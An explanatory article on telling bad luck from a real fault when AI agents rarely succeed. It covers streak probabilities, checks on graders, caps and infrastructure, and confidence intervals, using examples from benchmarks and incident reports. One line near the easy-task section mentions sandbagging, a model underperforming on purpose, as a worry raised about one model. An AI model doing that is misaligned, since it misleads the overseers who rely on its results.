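# Telling bad luck from a broken policy when AI payoffs are rare and skewed

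## Why long failure streaks are normal when success is rare

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model connected to software tools, that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as running code, searching documents or submitting an answer. On very hard tasks, even a working agent fails most of the time, so the people who run it need a way to tell bad luck from a fault. For example, an agent that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at hard research problems has about a 13% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, even when nothing is wrong with it.

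AI attempts at hard math problems have had success rates of 1% to 3%. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The model resolved two of them, or 3%, and the other 66 attempts hit the spending limit without an accepted proof. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which the success rate was 1% to 2%. It also reported mathematician Terence Tao's warning that failures rarely get published while successes spread widely. People who follow only the announcements will have a poor sense of how many failures occur between successes.

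### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback, called reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines a *policy* as the agent's way of choosing actions. In current agents, the policy is usually a trained model. An *attempt* is one complete try at a task, ending in a recorded result. The *base rate*, p, is the share of attempts on which a working agent succeeds.

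Reward is *sparse* when almost every attempt earns nothing. A payoff is *skewed* when a few good results supply most of the average. The 2% agent has both properties: it scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so its average score is 0.02 and its typical score is 0. (Its successes all count the same, which is a simplification, since real wins can differ greatly in value.)

A *defect* is a lasting change or fault, in the model or the system around it, that lowers the success rate. A *false alarm* means declaring a defect while the agent is working normally, and a *missed defect* means continuing as usual while a defect persists.

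### The chance of a streak

Start counting at an attempt chosen in advance. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the first two both fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and every further failure multiplies the result by the same factor. The chance of L straight failures is therefore

(1 − p)^L

The 2% agent has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of failing 50 times in a row and a 13% chance (0.98^100) of failing 100 times in a row. The chance first falls below 5%, a common threshold for calling a result surprising, at 149 failures. An agent that succeeds half the time reaches that threshold at five failures, since 0.5^5 is about 3%. An engineer used to agents that succeed half the time will start worrying about the 2% agent after about five failures, although its streak would have to be about thirty times longer to reach the same threshold.

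| Base rate | Chance of 100 straight failures | Shortest streak with a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | less than 1 in 10^30 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |

When the success rate p is small, the last column is close to 3/p, so halving p roughly doubles the streak length that should count as surprising. The 2% agent needs 50 attempts on average to reach its first success, but half the time it succeeds within 35. The average is higher because waiting times are skewed, with some running past 100 attempts.

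*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the same formula to a small coding agent. A task that the agent solves in one run out of ten has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of staying unsolved through eight runs. The agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Two modified versions of it made 664 runs on those 83 tasks and succeeded in 10. Nguyen does not credit the modifications for these successes, because the unchanged agent would also solve such tasks a few times if it ran more often.

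The fixed starting point matters because a failure streak of a given length is much more likely to appear somewhere in a long log, where somebody can pick it out afterwards, than to begin at a point chosen in advance.

### What the next attempt looks like after 100 failures

Suppose an agent with a 2% success rate has failed 100 times in a row. If the attempts are independent and the rate is constant, it still has a 2% chance of succeeding on attempt 101, and its expected wait for a success is still 50 attempts. The chance of 50 more failures is 0.98^150 divided by 0.98^100, which is 0.98^50, or about 36%, the same as at the start. Statisticians call this property memorylessness. Under these assumptions, the streak doesn't mean that a success is due or that the agent has become less likely to succeed.

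Memorylessness means that an agent whose success rate really is 2% still has a 2% chance of succeeding on its next attempt after 100 failures. But a streak that long makes it somewhat less likely that the agent is healthy. An observer can reasonably become less confident that the rate is still 2%, or that it ever was, since the figure is an estimate.

All of this depends on the two assumptions, and both can fail. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that repeated-attempt statistics can be read as probabilities of this kind only if the attempts are independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration. Retries that build on one another may not meet this condition. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) discusses Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of real software issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts.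 Independent attempts at a constant success rate would have reached 98.6%. Yang's explanation is that the failed attempt stays in the text the model reads when it tries again, which makes new errors more likely.

That mechanism is plausible, but the Verdent figures are weak evidence for it. Yang's model fits them almost perfectly because Yang set its one free parameter, the success rate after a failure, using the same 81.2%. The gap between actual results and what independent attempts would give is even larger for agents that began each retry afresh. One of them, USEagent, rose from 33.2% on one attempt to 49.5% within five, while independent attempts would give 86.7%. Yang attributes this second gap to differences in difficulty between tasks, which could also explain much of the Verdent gap.

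When tasks differ in difficulty, the chance of a long failure streak depends on how the attempts are spread across them. Suppose an agent always solves two of 100 tasks and never solves the other 98, so its average success rate is 2%. If it tries each task once, it cannot fail all 100 attempts. If it picks one task at random and tries it 100 times, it fails every time with probability 98%. The chance of 100 failures is 13% only if it draws a task at random for each attempt.

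Real agents sit somewhere between this caricature and a uniform 2% success rate. After the benchmark run, Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Over all attempts, including the benchmark run, it resolved one of the Erdős conjectures in six attempts out of six and two others in one out of three, but it resolved none of 56 more in 172 attempts. The four other models in the benchmark all scored zero out of 68, and these zeros are better evidence of a real difference than the simple formula suggests. Under that formula, which assumes interchangeable tasks, a model with a 2% base rate would score zero about one time in four. But both of GPT-6 Astra's benchmark successes were on conjectures that it resolved every time it tried, so a model equally strong on those two would almost never have scored zero.

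Assume that the 2% agent starts every attempt with a clean context, on a task drawn at random from a large, unchanging pool. The formula then holds exactly, however much the tasks differ in difficulty, because the chance of success on each draw is the average of the success rates on the individual tasks.

### Four explanations for the same 100 failures

Bad luck is one, and the 13% belongs to it: the agent, its tools and its tasks are all as they were.

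Another possible explanation is that the policy got worse, so the agent now chooses worse actions and p has dropped. Someone may have installed a new version of the model, or further training may have damaged an ability that the tasks require.

The fault may also lie outside the model, in the tools, the machines or the program that grades the result. In *h1* (2026), a report on an AI system for proving theorems, all 16 attempts at Erdős problem 125 ended when the proof-checking software timed out, and all were recorded as failures. By Adamczewski and Bloom's account, a different AI agent had already resolved that problem, so it was within reach. A timeout can come from a slow checker or from a proof too heavy for any checker, and the 16 recorded failures don't show which was the cause. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded attempts cut short by an infrastructure failure, so a crashed machine could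 not lengthen a streak.

A long failure streak can also mean that the tasks have become harder. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solves 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones. If three quarters of the tasks are hard, its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If nine tenths are hard, the rate falls to 26%, even though the agent hasn't changed. One sign of hard tasks is that different models fail in the same place. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding models on 280 chains of 20 requests each. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, against 5.4% if the positions had been unrelated. There were 44 chains that no model completed on its first attempt. After eight attempts per model, only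 19 remained uncompleted, so more than half of the 44 were possible but unlikely to be completed in a single attempt.

How hard a problem is depends on the agent attempting it. GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the benchmark's 68 conjectures across all its attempts in the original study. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's public record, listed 17 as solved by 29 October 2026.

A string of failures alone can't show whether the policy got worse, a tool broke or the pool got harder. If the success rate p has dropped to 0.5%, the chance of 100 straight failures is 61%, whichever of the three caused the drop. The differences show up in what happens during the attempts. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, compares several models with low success rates and finds that they fail in different ways. Qwen used up its whole budget on 37.3% of its attempts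 and spent 48.5 minutes on an average failure. Haiku never ran out of budget. When it failed, it gave up or finished after 7.7 minutes on average, and on 74.9% of its attempts it returned work no better than the starting point.

### Two errors, and the trade between them

The operator of an agent needs a rule for when to declare a defect, and any such rule can flag a working agent or miss a broken one. Suppose the defect is a drop in the success rate from 2% to 0.5%, and the operator checks for it by counting the successes in 149 attempts. The operator declares a defect if the count is at or below some limit.

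| Declare a defect at | False alarm, if the rate is still 2% | Missed defect, if the rate is now 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes | 4.9% | 53% |
| 0 or 1 success | 20% | 17% |
| 0, 1 or 2 successes | 43% | 4% |

The cautious rule in the top row rarely flags a healthy agent, but it misses the defect more often than not, because an agent with a 0.5% success rate still has an even chance of at least one success in 149 attempts. Loosening the rule catches more defects but also flags more healthy agents. Even the strictest possible rule, which is to act only on zero successes, will catch an agent that can no longer succeed at all. With only 100 attempts, that rule already has a false-alarm rate of 13%.

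No cleverer way of reading the same 149 results avoids the trade. An inequality due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, which Yang uses in a proof about retrying agents, sets a floor under the sum of the two error probabilities. The floor is 1 − √K × H, where K is the number of attempts and H, the Hellinger distance, measures how far apart the two success rates are:

H² = (√p₀ − √p₁)² + (√(1 − p₀) − √(1 − p₁))²

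For rates of 2% and 0.5%, H is about 0.071, so the floor on the sum of the two errors after 149 attempts is 13%. This floor is loose, because the middle rule in the table has the smallest sum that any rule can achieve with these data, and its sum is 37%.

More attempts do reduce both errors. With 600, declaring a defect at six successes or fewer keeps each error under 5%. But 600 attempts could cost $180,000 at the limit of $300 per attempt that Adamczewski and Bloom set, and the agent would be running with any defect the whole time.

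## Checking whether the fault lies outside the model

Suppose the 2% agent has failed 100 times in a row. Before anyone tests the streak statistically, it's worth checking whether those attempts could have succeeded at all. A grading program that rejects every answer would always produce 100 zeros, while a healthy agent would produce them 13% of the time through bad luck. The streak is only about 7.5 times likelier with the broken grader than with bad luck, so it doesn't settle which one is the cause. Reading the logs of a few attempts may settle it, and costs almost nothing compared with the $180,000 that 600 more attempts could cost.

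These checks cover most faults outside the model, roughly from cheapest to dearest:

1. Did the attempts finish, or did a length cap, a time limit or a crash end them?
2. Did the grader receive the whole answer and read it correctly?
3. Does a known-good solution pass?
4. Does the agent still pass easy tasks?
5. What changed, and when?

Looking for unfinished or misread answers requires only stored logs, and testing a known-good solution requires running the grader once, without the model. Testing the model on easy tasks requires some new attempts, and tracing a change can take weeks. Besides saving effort, this order helps because the earlier checks affect how to interpret the later ones. For example, if a length cap cuts off every answer, a failure on an easy task is not evidence about the model.

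### Attempts that never finished

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a language model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The reward stayed flat because the software limited each answer to 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model needed more than that to show its working, so every attempt was cut off before the grader had anything to score. Someone who saw only the flat reward would naturally have suspected the reward function, the learning rate or the training algorithm.

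| Version | Cap on each answer | Attempts cut off | Reward, out of about 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 tokens | 100% | none: malformed answers |
| 2 | longer, exact figure missing | fewer, exact figure missing | missing |
| 3 | 1,024 tokens | about 3% | 2.96 |

This isn't a clean experiment. The middle row is mostly blank, and the 2.96 reflects the training that the longer cap made possible as well as the cap itself. But when the software cuts off 100% of attempts, nobody needs a clean experiment to see why the score is zero. Verma's advice for a flat reward is to ask whether the attempts finish, then whether the reward function is extracting an answer, and only then whether attempts at the same task ever score differently. (That last question matters most for runs that get no reward although the setup works.)

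A truncated attempt can still be the model's fault. If the cap used to be generous enough and the model has started to write longer answers, the policy has changed, and attempts now fail at the cap because of that change. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out technical jobs at a computer's command line, saw something close to this in August 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the time limit or the output cap, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on its run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. One test is to raise the limit and repeat a handful of the truncated attempts. If they now succeed, the limit was too tight for this model, and the operator can decide whether to pay for the longer answers. The same test would help with the 16 timed-out proofs in *h1*.

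Limits on memory and processing power are harder to spot, because an attempt can run out of memory halfway through and leave a log that looks like an ordinary failure. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Gian Segato ran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench under six resource settings, using the same Claude model and tasks each time. The strictest setting stopped an attempt as soon as it exceeded the memory or processing power that the benchmark recommends for the task, while the loosest set no limit.

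Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under the strictest resource limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points over the same range. Up to three times the recommended resources, the change in success was within the noise, because most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before. On one statistical modelling task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory during the installation, before writing any of the solution.

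If 5.8% of the 2% agent's attempts crash at random, its success rate drops to 1.88%, and the chance of 100 straight failures rises from 13% to 15%. Random crashes on that scale can't explain a long streak of failures. A memory ceiling that rules out one approach might explain one, if the agent's rare successes all depend on that approach. So an operator who finds a few crashed attempts in the log should check both how many there were and what the agent was doing when they crashed.

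The size of the effect depends on the tasks. Anthropic found that five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Its engineers have also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured this formally.

### Answers the grader misread

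An attempt can finish but produce output that the grader can't read. Verma describes a newly trained model that looked broken when evaluated on grade-school math problems. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, which used up the 512-token limit. The grading script found no final answer, so it searched the text for a number instead and picked up intermediate results. The model scored 90.5% with a 2,048-token limit, reasoning mode switched off, and a script that accepted only an answer in a marked box.

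Verma also ran the original, untrained model through the repaired script, and it scored 89.5%. On 200 problems, the difference of one point has a standard error of about three, so the trained model was neither broken nor measurably better. Without that comparison, the repair could easily have passed for a training success. (Because the repair changed three things at once, it doesn't show which of them did the most damage.)

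The fallback rule had hidden the grader's fault by finding a number in nearly every answer. A strict script finds fewer answers, but its failures are easier to diagnose. However, the script that Verma prints gives no credit to any answer with more than one box, even a correct solution that also boxes an intermediate result. It helps to record "wrong", "unreadable" and "unfinished" as separate outcomes, because a working agent could well give a hundred wrong answers through bad luck but shouldn't give a hundred unreadable ones.

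Graders can also reject a correct answer that they have parsed correctly. For example, a script that compares text character by character will treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different numbers. For an agent that succeeds half the time, an error like this lowers the score, and someone will probably notice correct answers among the rejects. But the 2% agent produces only about two correct answers in 100 attempts, so a person who spot-checks ten failures will most likely see only wrong answers.

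### Known-good solutions and faulty tasks

A better test of the grader is to give it an answer that ought to pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a working answer that passes all the graders, to show that the task is solvable and the graders are set up correctly. Its rule of thumb is that when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts at one task, the task is usually broken. For example, an audit of Terminal-Bench found that a task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one particular location.

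The rule of thumb works less well for very hard problems, where long streaks of failures are normal even on a sound task. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts at 56 Erdős conjectures are no sign that the conjectures were badly posed, since mathematicians had failed at them too. An open problem has no reference solution to submit as a test, but the operator of the 2% agent presumably has the answers from its past successes and can resubmit one. If an answer that passed last month now fails, the grader or the task has changed, and no further statistics are needed to show it. A published proof of a solved problem in the same format would also work for this test.

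Known-bad answers are also worth submitting. If an empty file passes, some of the agent's recorded successes may be false, which would make its base rate too high.

Terminal-Bench (2026) shows how common faulty tasks can be in a widely used benchmark. In May 2026 its maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine had stopped working properly because something online that they relied on had changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, such as a task that asked for a database query in one dialect and checked for another. Most of the agents the maintainers compared did better on the repaired version, and the largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

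Several of the repaired tasks were ones that no agent had solved before. After the repairs, no task in the benchmark remained unsolved. This is good support for Anthropic's rule of thumb, at least on tasks written with a solution in mind. The details also show two limits of a reference solution. It has to be rerun from time to time, because a task can break long after its author tested it. It also tests only one way to solve the task, so it can pass comfortably while a different valid solution runs out of memory.

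Human reviewers had screened SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, for quality, but its grading still had errors in both directions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions and because models had seen some of the problems in training. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined the opposite error, in which the grader passes solutions it should reject. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and would have rejected many that the automatic grader had passed. Some of these rejections reflect a difference in standards, since maintainers can reject working code for poor quality.

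Only wrongful rejections lengthen a failure streak, but wrongful acceptances inflate the estimated base rate against which the streak is judged. Suppose half of the 2% agent's recorded successes were bad answers that the grader wrongly accepted, and the operator then installs a stricter grader. The recorded success rate falls to 1%, and the chance of 100 straight failures rises from 13% to 37%, even though nothing is wrong with the agent or the new grader.

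### Easy tasks as a control

Once a known-good solution passes, the operator can test the agent on tasks it nearly always solves. Anthropic recommends keeping a permanent set of these tasks, with a success rate close to 100%, so that any clear drop means something has broken.

Easy tasks are useful here for a statistical reason. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed on each of two versions of an agent to detect a change in the success rate from p₀ to p₁:

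n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change, or 80% power. The formula is for unpaired attempts, meaning the two versions are not matched task by task.

Detecting a fall in the success rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 attempts per version. A set of 20 easy tasks can reveal the same fault in far fewer attempts if the fault also halves the success rate on those tasks. If the healthy agent passes each task 95% of the time, it will fail five or more of the 20 in about one round in 400. With the fault, it will fail five or more in 99.7% of rounds.

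Testing with easy control tasks assumes that the fault affects them as much as it affects hard ones. A lost database password or a crashed tool probably does. A length cap may not, because easy tasks have short answers that fit under it, and neither may a memory limit that only ambitious approaches reach. It helps to include some control tasks that are easy but long, with many steps and heavy tool use, so that they rely on the same systems as the hard ones. Normal results on these tasks rule out a general breakdown, but not a fault that appears only near the limit of what the agent can do.

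A model might also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging, and passing easy tasks would not rule this out. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sandbagging among the worries about one recent model.

### What changed, and when

If these checks find nothing, the remaining step is to list every change to the model, its instructions, its tools, the grader and the machines, with dates, and compare the list with the record of results. When successes are rare, this comparison can date a fault only roughly. Suppose a faulty update stops the 2% agent from ever succeeding again. Its last success will fall about 50 attempts before the update on average, because successes are that far apart. An operator who looks only at changes made around the last success will usually be looking too early, and the cause, if there is one, could lie almost anywhere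 in the streak of failures.

Two episodes at Anthropic show how hard the search can be, even for a company with full access to its own systems and far more data. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September 2025 to three separate infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into the output, and the third made the system choose worse responses more often than it should have. Anthropic's status page, quoted by Willison (2025), states that one bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger impact from 29 August. Another overlapped with it from 26 August to 5 September and also affected Claude Haiku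 3.5.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance. Even in the worst hour, it affected only 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

An agent sends many requests per attempt, so the effect of a fault in 16% of requests depends on how the bad requests are spread across attempts. If all the requests in an attempt go to the same server, 16% of attempts meet the fault. Even if all of those attempts fail, the agent's success rate drops only from 2% to 1.7%. If the bad requests are scattered at random and an attempt makes ten requests, 83% of attempts contain at least one bad request (1 − 0.84^10). In the worst case, where a single bad response ruins the attempt, the success rate falls to 0.35%, and the chance of 100 straight failures rises to 70%. The share of requests affected,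 which companies tend to publish, can therefore greatly understate the damage to long tasks.

The second episode, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The faults were in the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its tools, standing instructions and memory of the session. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

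| Change | In force | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less thinking before each action, in return for shorter waits |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, with a bug that repeated the removal on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 | 16 April to 20 April | Worse code |

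Each change affected different users on a different schedule. Together, the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which was hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company began investigating in early March and resolved the last of the three problems on 20 April.

Anthropic's internal tests missed the problems. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which test sessions rarely do. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displays the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. The code had passed human and automated review and several layers of tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic had also tested the word limits for several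 weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran. Its engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time, using a broader set of tests, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting, but it judged the faster responses worth the loss. The company writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is true in the sense that the model itself stayed the same. But for a user running hard tasks on the default setting, the change was a defect because it lastingly lowered the success rate.

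A 3% drop is very hard to see in ordinary testing. Anthropic doesn't give the score that it started from, so take a fall from 60% to 57% as an illustration. The formula above gives

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.245) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

attempts on each version. A single pass through a benchmark is nowhere near enough. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass they picked. If a similar fault cut the success rate of the 2% agent by the same twentieth, from 2% to 1.9%, detecting it would take around 300,000 attempts per version. Nobody will find a fault of that size by counting rare successes. Fortunately, a fault that small also can't explain a long streak.

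MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the AI companies, began testing Claude Code daily for such declines after the September 2025 postmortem. It ran 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. In late January 2026, its tracker showed that the pass rate had fallen from 58% to 54% over a month. A poster in the Hacker News discussion archived by frontpage called the drop statistically significant. In the same discussion, a member of the Claude Code team said the company had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January.

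The harness fault doesn't explain the four-point drop in the 30-day average on its own. It lasted three days at most, so it would have had to lower the score by about 40 points on each of those days, from 58% to 18%. A drop that large would have been visible even in the tracker's noisy daily figures. The timing shows that a real fault occurred that month, but it doesn't show that the fault caused most of the decline, and it offers no evidence that the model had changed.

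The tracker couldn't have separated the model's effect from the harness's anyway. MarginLab says that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code, according to the description quoted in FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. That is sensible for measuring what users get, but it means that any change in the score could come from either the model or the harness. Harnesses alone can matter this much. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found differences of up to 8 points for the same model. Separating the two effects requires holding either the model or the harness fixed. In the April 2026 episode, for example, users who called Claude directly through Anthropic's API were not affected, so running the same tasks that way would have pointed to the harness.

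Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, objected in the Hacker News discussion that the tracker ran only 50 tasks once a day, so much of the movement in its scores could be chance. Press would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. This objection is decisive against drawing conclusions from one day's score. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a later version of the tracker set the threshold for a significant change at about 13.8 points for one day's 50 results and 2.3 points for 1,400 results, roughly a month's worth.

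The objection is weaker against the monthly figure, but it still has some force. If the baseline also comes from about 1,500 independent attempts, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 3.5 points only one time in twenty, and the score fell by four. However, those attempts all came from a small set of tasks. If the tracker repeated the same 50 tasks every day, two that went from always solved to never solved would lower the score by four points. Nine Terminal-Bench tasks went wrong because something on the internet had changed, and a month of extra data wouldn't have helped anyone notice that. Someone would have had to look at the scores task by task.

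Press's schedule would also have been expensive. The tracker's maker said that running 50 tasks a day cost $100 to $150 at standard prices. Press asked for 1,500 to 3,000 attempts a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 at the same rate. Rules for raising an alarm during continuous use, which try to get more out of a modest daily budget, are a separate topic.

The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were backed by much less evidence. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese technology news story, reported that users felt the model had become less intelligent within days of its release. Chinese-language users seemed to be the most affected, and many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. OpenAI released an update on 15 September, and some users said it helped but did not fully fix the problem.

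The story cites a web page that tries to identify which model is really answering by asking it for random numbers, which language models tend to choose in characteristic ways. If this works, it takes far less effort than measuring a success rate, because finding a substituted model would immediately explain a failure streak. But the story gives no error rates for the check and no success rates from before and after the supposed decline. No public measurement appears to have settled the question since.

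Complaints like these are sometimes right. Editor J recounts in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that in May 2026 the head of OpenAI's coding agent confirmed that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in that agent over the previous 48 hours. But people complain after almost every release, including releases where nobody ever finds a fault. Someone whose Astra agent began a long streak in mid-September 2026 would have good reason to check which model was answering, but little reason to assume that the complaints explained the streak.

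### The failures already on record

When one of these checks finds a fault, the operator has to decide what to do with the 100 recorded failures. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have a useful convention for this, which they build into the benchmark's version numbers. If the tasks, tools or computing resources change, old attempts no longer count and the agent has to run again. If only the grader changes, the old answers just need regrading.

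Regrading stored answers is especially useful when an agent rarely succeeds, because it requires no new attempts. If the grader was broken throughout, 100 stored answers from a working agent with a 2% success rate contain two successes on average, and there is an 87% chance of at least one. Finding one ends the streak of failures. If the repaired grader also rejects all 100, the streak is real, but it could still come from either bad luck or a broken policy.

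Attempts that a cap or a crash cut short can't be recovered this way, because nobody knows how they would have ended. The operator should leave them out of the count, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with infrastructure failures, and run them again. The decision to exclude an attempt must depend on the fault and never on the result, because people look for excuses for failures but seldom for successes. Suppose an agent has 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, and its operator finds reasons to discard 200 of the failures. The measured success rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, so the chance that the next 100 attempts all fail appears to be 8% when it is really 13%.

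## Estimating how often a working agent succeeds

The calculations so far treat the agent's 2% success rate as known. In practice, the operator has to estimate it from past attempts, few of which succeeded. Suppose the 2% comes from 4 successes in 200 attempts. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from about 0.5% to 5%. An agent with a 5% success rate has about 1 chance in 2,000 of failing 149 times in a row. At the lower end of the interval, the chance is 44%. The operator therefore can't determine from 200 attempts whether such a streak is close to impossible for this agent or quite ordinary.

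### Few successes, wide intervals

The method of calculating the interval matters when successes are few. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as if the errors followed a bell curve. After zero successes it has zero width, which would mean that a few failures prove the agent can never succeed. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval instead:

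(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. Its lower end is the success rate at which an agent would have a 2.5% chance of four or more successes in 200 attempts.

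| Method | 95% interval for 4 successes in 200 | Chance of 149 straight failures at the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.06% to 3.9% | 91% |
| Wilson | 0.8% to 5.0% | 31% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 5.0% | 44% |

The last two are both defensible, though Clopper–Pearson tends to give wider intervals than necessary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against bell-curve methods for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points. Even that threshold is too low for an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, because a few hundred attempts contain only a handful of successes.

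It's possible to allow for the uncertainty without settling on any one rate. Put the 200 old attempts together with the 149 new failures, which makes 349 attempts and 4 successes. If the rate never changed, the four successes could equally well have fallen anywhere among the 349. The chance that all four fell in the first 200 is

(200/349) × (199/348) × (198/347) × (197/346) ≈ 11%

This is Fisher's exact test, and it gives a probability more than double the 5% we get by treating the 2% as known. The streak would have to reach 222 failures before the probability dropped below 5%. With 20 successes in 1,000 past attempts, also 2%, the probability of 149 straight failures is 6%, so with that much data the uncertainty about the base rate hardly matters.

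### An agent with no successes yet

A new agent may have no successes on record at all. The operator can still put an upper limit on its success rate by asking how high the rate could be before n straight failures became surprising. Set the chance of n failures to 5% and take logarithms:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 attempts with no success, the 95% upper bound is about 3%, so the agent could still be a working one that succeeds 2% of the time. After 149 failures, the bound is 2%. The approximation is inaccurate for very few attempts, so it's better to solve the first equation exactly, which gives an upper bound of 63% after three failures.

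*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The review also warns that the rule can overstate how common such side effects are. It is easy to make the same mistake with agents by treating the 26% upper bound from ten failures as the expected success rate.

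*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to conversations between customers and an AI agent. If 150 conversations in a row bring up no new kind of decision, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of future ones will. This holds only if they fixed the 150 in advance, and they must restart the count when the mix of tasks changes. The rule also fails when someone selects the attempts by their results. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts at 56 Erdős conjectures would give an upper bound of 1.7% on its success rate, but those 56 were grouped together only because the model never resolved them.

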